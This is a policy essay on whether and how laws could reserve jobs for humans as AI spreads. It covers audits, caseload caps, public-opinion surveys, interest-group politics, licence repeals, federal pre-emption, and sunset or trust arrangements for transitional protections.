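Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* warns that AI can increase the number of decisions much faster than a company can find people to inspect them. This is a serious problem for supervisors who try to read a fixed share of the output, but less so for an outside audit. An inspector who re-examines 400 randomly chosen decisions can estimate the share of bad ones to within about five percentage points, whether the company made 10,000 or 10 million. At three hours each, that takes 1,200 hours. The larger problem is that audits protect quality rather than jobs. If the AI is accurate and the reviewers catch the planted errors, the company passes whether it employs 33 professionals or fewer.

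Courts have tried a narrow form of mandatory human sign-off. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The signer vouches only for facts that anyone can check, so complying costs little but also creates little work. Charlotin has already built software that checks references automatically.

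Rules on imported services would have to apply where the customer is. Illinois does this by covering therapy offered over the internet. A state can enforce such a rule against a company with local offices or bank accounts. It can also forbid local businesses to buy from unlicensed suppliers, since an auditor could find the invoices. It has little power over a foreign website that a resident uses privately. Trading partners may also retaliate, and that would hurt exporters who have nothing to do with the reserved occupation.

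### When the aim is only to slow change

Supporters of a transitional reservation can reply that it does not need to prevent all evasion. If the aim is to give current workers time, as with the gradual phasing-in that Gates suggests, a rule that employers slowly get round may achieve much of that at a lower cost than strict enforcement.

The reply is partly right, as the earlier example of 100 professionals with fixed demand shows. Suppose four of them retire or quit each year and nobody replaces them. If the occupation shrinks to 33 people in three years, attrition accounts for 12 of the 67 lost posts and 55 people lose their jobs. If the decline takes ten years, attrition accounts for 40 and 27 people lose their jobs. If it takes 17 years, attrition accounts for all 67 and nobody loses their job. The delay doesn't help newcomers, because the occupation hires none of them until the decline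 is over.

But evasion rarely spreads at the steady pace at which workers retire. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, automated review overtook human review within months of the new target. A rule may hold for years while the tools are poor, then fail when they improve, causing the sudden job losses it was meant to prevent. It may also fail first for people whose work is easiest to send abroad, whether or not they need the most time to adjust.

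Nominal approval, where a professional signs thousands of decisions without properly reviewing them, is a particularly poor way to slow change. Almost all the jobs still disappear, while the professional remains legally responsible for the decisions and customers believe that somebody has looked at their cases.

A government that wants a ten-year transition could plan it openly by capping each professional's caseload at 500 cases a year and raising the cap by about 12% annually. After ten years the cap would reach 1,500, the most a professional can handle with AI. Employers would know how much automation the law allowed each year, and workers would know roughly how many jobs would remain. But the government would have to keep raising the cap every year, even when professionals were losing their jobs and asking it to stop.

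## Public support and how long protections last

A government that planned to raise a caseload cap every year, or to reserve an occupation for humans for decades, would need voters to keep supporting, or at least tolerating, the rule. Americans tell pollsters they want workers protected from AI, yet they would let machines do most kinds of work once the machines were good enough.

### Which jobs Americans would keep from AI

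Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults for *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper. They wanted to distinguish people who think AI would do a job badly from people who think a machine should not do it at all. The survey covered 940 occupations. Each participant read the titles and standard descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations and rated each one twice, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

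*Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) quotes the wording of the survey questions. The first questions began "Given current capabilities" and asked whether AI should assist workers with a job's core tasks or take those tasks over completely. Participants then had to imagine an AI that outperformed people at the same tasks and cost much less. Most raters supported full automation in 30.0% of occupations with current AI, and in 58.3% with the better and cheaper AI.

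Participants also responded to seven statements about whether using AI in the job was wrong in itself, such as "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Friis and Riley averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. They treated an occupation as morally off-limits if its average exceeded the midpoint of 4 by more than the margin of error. About 12% of occupations met that test. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the highest and lowest scores.

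| Strongest objections | Score | Weakest objections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transport planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

These results support Gates's choice of childcare, and the score for judges suggests that people would also object to an AI jury. But the 12% is a share of occupations, not of workers, so it isn't directly comparable with his upper limit of 40% of jobs. In about 30% more occupations, most raters opposed automation even by a superior AI, although they had no clear moral objection to automating the work. Some may have doubted that such an AI was possible, or worried about the workers.

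The scores for single occupations are rough because only about 25 people rated each one. If half of 25 people support automating a job, the true figure could be as low as 30% or as high as 70%. The totals across 940 occupations are more reliable.

The survey is also a better guide to permanent reservations than to transitional ones. Respondents were told that AI would be cheaper and better, but not what would happen to the worker. Friis and Riley found that public support for automating cashiers exceeded the current technology's ability to replace them, yet Rhode Island has just passed a law to protect cashiers' jobs. Shoppers may accept the machine but still object to the clerk losing her income.

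In *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026) tested how AI's effects on jobs and profits changed public demand for regulation in 11 countries in spring 2024. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI created new jobs alongside the losses. Left-leaning people wanted stricter rules, but the effect on jobs changed opinions across the political spectrum. Support for protecting jobs therefore probably depends on whether displaced workers can find other work.

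Attitudes to human decision-makers also depend on beliefs about performance. Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson asked 9,000 people to choose between a human and an algorithm for approving loans or releasing defendants before trial. According to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI* (2026), 56% of those who thought algorithms did better chose the algorithm for pretrial release, while 63% of those who thought humans did better chose the human. Some participants may have chosen their belief to suit their preference, so this evidence is only suggestive. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* finds that most people do not oppose using AI, but that most opponents would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial.

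Protection that followed public opinion would not go to the people who need it most. Friis and Riley report that occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionately white and female workers. Childcare is an exception to the pay pattern.

### What people say about protecting workers

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast; the share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, while about half said the same of innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

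Young people have become more worried. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. The share among people over 64 rose only from 58% to 63%.

People who want protection from AI job losses may not want particular jobs reserved for humans. Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for Democrats, asked 6,594 people in March 2026 how the government should protect Americans from AI job losses. Of these, 54% wanted the government to make sure new jobs were available, and 17% preferred direct payments (Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026)). The question did not offer keeping the old jobs as an option. The answers suggest that people prefer work to payments, which makes a buyout harder to sell politically than the economics would imply.

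Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents favour strict regulation of AI because of its risks, while 25% favour minimal regulation. The researchers add that people are fairly comfortable with AI having a role as long as it does not make the final decision. A legislature could satisfy that preference by requiring a human to sign off on AI decisions, which would keep very few people employed.

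Answers also depend on wording. In the Blue Rose poll, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job for any reason. Losing a job for any reason includes losing one to AI, so mentioning AI seems to have raised concern.

### What happens when people have to pay

People can say that protecting workers is important without giving anything up. When Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping displaced workers and encouraging innovation, 58% chose the workers and 20% chose innovation, but the cost mentioned in the question was lower profits for technology companies. When the firm asked who should fund a protection programme, the options it offered were a tax on companies that profit from AI or a tax on people with more than $50 million.

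People respond differently when they would have to pay themselves. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that only 12% would support a data centre that raised monthly energy prices by $50. In the same poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. Support for a data centre is not a direct measure of support for reserving jobs, but the answers suggest that many people who worry about AI and work worry more about their bills.

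In the earlier example of a $60,000 worker whom a $10,000 AI could replace, reserving the job cost $50,000 a year. Reserving a million such jobs would cost $50 billion a year, or about $385 for each of roughly 130 million American households. Reserving ten million would cost each household about $3,850. The country as a whole would lose less, because part of the money goes to the protected workers. A poll that named those two household costs would measure support for job reservation much better than one that asked whether workers matter.

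However, voters may never see how much a reservation costs, because they pay for it through higher prices. A government usually has to fund a buyout with a tax that appears in its budget, so politicians have a reason to choose the reservation even when the buyout would cost less.

### Why a small group can win

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with much to lose often defeats a large one. Suppose a rule gives 10,000 workers an extra $20,000 a year each and costs 100 million customers $3 each. Customers lose $300 million in total, while workers gain $200 million. But each customer, like a New Jersey driver, has too little at stake to campaign for repeal, and would save the $3 anyway if others campaigned and won. The workers each have enough at stake to defend the rule, and a union or professional association can collect dues to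 campaign for all of them.

Gary Becker, another economist, argued in 1983 that waste limits this advantage. The more a rule costs its opponents for every dollar it gives its beneficiaries, the harder the opponents fight it. Cheaper AI raises that cost, because employers give up larger savings by keeping workers. When AI costs $55,000, the employer of the $60,000 worker gives up $5,000 a year by keeping her, a quarter of the $20,000 a year she would lose without her job. When AI costs $10,000, the employer gives up $50,000, two and a half times what she would lose.

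Large employers and AI companies are also few and well organised, unlike drivers who buy petrol. A new company can also organise its customers. New York City long limited the number of taxis by requiring each to have a permit called a medallion, and in 2014 medallions sold for over $1 million. Uber and its competitors then put tens of thousands of cars on the streets without medallions. When the mayor proposed a cap on these cars in 2015, Uber used its app to rally passengers against him, and he backed down. The city imposed a cap in 2018, but by then medallions had lost most of their value and many drivers could not repay the loans they had taken out to buy them.

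The workers most exposed to AI are poorly placed for such a fight. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40% of white-collar workers think it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation will replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Yet Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) reports that just under 6% of American private-sector workers belong to unions, and that membership is rarer in the jobs most exposed to AI. Olson's argument applies to workers who are already organised, such as doctors and lawyers, so it offers little reassurance to office administrators.

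### How often states repeal licences

In a 2015 article for the *Monthly Labor Review*, Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years in which an American state had abolished an occupational licence. Attempts were more common, but members of the occupation usually defeated them. Even successful repeals do not always last. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013.

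This record fits Olson's theory but also has other explanations. Some licences survive because they protect customers, and voters would keep them even if nobody lobbied. The count also leaves out licences that states narrowed instead of abolishing. Many states have exempted hair braiders, for example, and North Carolina narrowed its licence for legal software. Repeal has become somewhat easier since 2015. Florida, for example, dropped several minor licences at once in 2020.

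Staffing rules seem more fragile than licences, since most states with self-service petrol bans dropped them and railroads persuaded voters to set aside full-crew laws. One likely reason is that licensed workers can still use new machines, so their employers can tolerate licensing, while a rule that stops businesses from saving labour gives them a reason to fight it. The survival of licences is therefore weak evidence that a law that really kept AI out of an occupation would last as long.

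### What could overturn the rules or spread them

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. By October 2025 President Trump's administration had threatened to cut funding to states whose AI rules might hold back innovation, Bloomberg Government reported. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

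Federal pre-emption threatens some reservations more than others. Illinois's therapy act names AI, so a federal law against state AI regulation could cover it. Ordinary medical licensing laws do not mention AI, but they keep software from practising medicine just as effectively. Congress would have to go much further to override those licensing laws, because states have licensed professions for more than a century.

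In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 52% of Americans want the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI and 15% want the states to. But 65% also say government has done too little, so the preference for federal leadership is not support for blocking state rules without replacing them. A federal law could also make it harder to undo a rule reserving jobs for humans by applying it nationwide, as the House committee's two-person train crew measure would.

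States are copying one another's limits on AI. According to Brookings, legislators in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania have introduced bills modelled on Illinois laws that bar AI from replacing mental health professionals and community college teachers. California law defines community college faculty as human. Each copy makes such rules look more normal and gives their supporters another organised group to work with. It also gives companies that operate nationally more reason to ask Congress to override state laws.

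Foreign competition can turn even protected workers against the rule that reserves their jobs for humans. An accounting firm that must use human accountants and loses clients to automated foreign competitors will start lobbying for repeal, and its employees may join it if they expect the firm to close.

Budget pressure can weaken protections for jobs that the government pays for. If a state reserves teaching for humans, it pays the difference in cost between a teacher and an AI tutor, and legislators have to fund that difference every year. In a recession, they can save the money by allowing AI to teach. If the state reserves supermarket checkout jobs, shoppers pay the extra cost through higher prices, so repealing the rule would not help balance the budget.

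A transitional reservation also loses some of its defenders every year by design, as protected workers retire. Brookings wants policies for AI and work to be bargains that can outlast a term of office, and gives Social Security and Medicare as models. Those programmes keep their defenders because new people qualify every year. The cost of a transitional reservation falls as workers retire, so opponents gain less from repealing it, but the last few hundred protected workers may still be easy to abandon. Their union might trade away their guarantee for a raise that benefits its younger majority.

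### Making a temporary promise hold

A transitional reservation can fail if the government gives in to the temptation that Rebelo and colleagues describe and extends it when the end date arrives, or if it withdraws the protection early, after workers have given up something in return. Economists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a promise that made sense when the government gave it may not suit the government later. Workers have little reason to retrain if they expect an extension, and they will refuse to give up their veto over the machines if they expect the government to break its promise.

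A sunset date, on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, mainly addresses the first danger. Supporters of a rule then have to pass a bill to keep it, whereas a rule with no end date stays in force if the legislature does nothing. Colorado introduced the first general system of sunset reviews for state agencies in 1976. In 2019 its legislature voted to go on licensing the managers of homeowners' associations, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill. The licence lapsed as a result, which a veto could not have achieved if the licence had had no end date.

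Sunset dates are unreliable, though. Many states had sunset reviews during the decades when Thornton and Timmons found only eight repeals, so legislatures must usually have renewed the licences. A government could also phase out the protection to avoid displacing a whole occupation on one date. If the original law schedules each step, stopping the phase-out would take a new vote.

Setting money aside in advance helps protect workers against a broken promise. Paying the $239,000 buyout from the earlier example to 10,000 workers would take about $2.4 billion. An employer that could not afford this might pay the first five years of compensation, about $92,000 per worker, into an independent trust and promise the rest. Unlike the longshoremen's first fund, the trust would need enough money to cover the extra workers if machines displace more people than expected.

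A closed list of beneficiaries keeps the cost from growing, and the lifetime jobs of New York's printers show that such a list can work. The cut-off date for qualifying should be in the past, or people will rush into the occupation. The list should also be part of a contract with each worker, because American courts generally presume that an ordinary statute does not bind later legislatures. A worker whose protection rests only on a statute may have no claim if that protection ends.

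These remedies work best together. The employer or government could give each person on the list a contract backed by money held in trust, while any rule that reserves the posts themselves expires on a fixed schedule. None of this helps new entrants, so a government would need a separate policy for the young. In the Blue Rose poll, more Americans were concerned that AI would leave young people with fewer job opportunities (79%) than feared that it would cost them or a relative a job within a year (56%).
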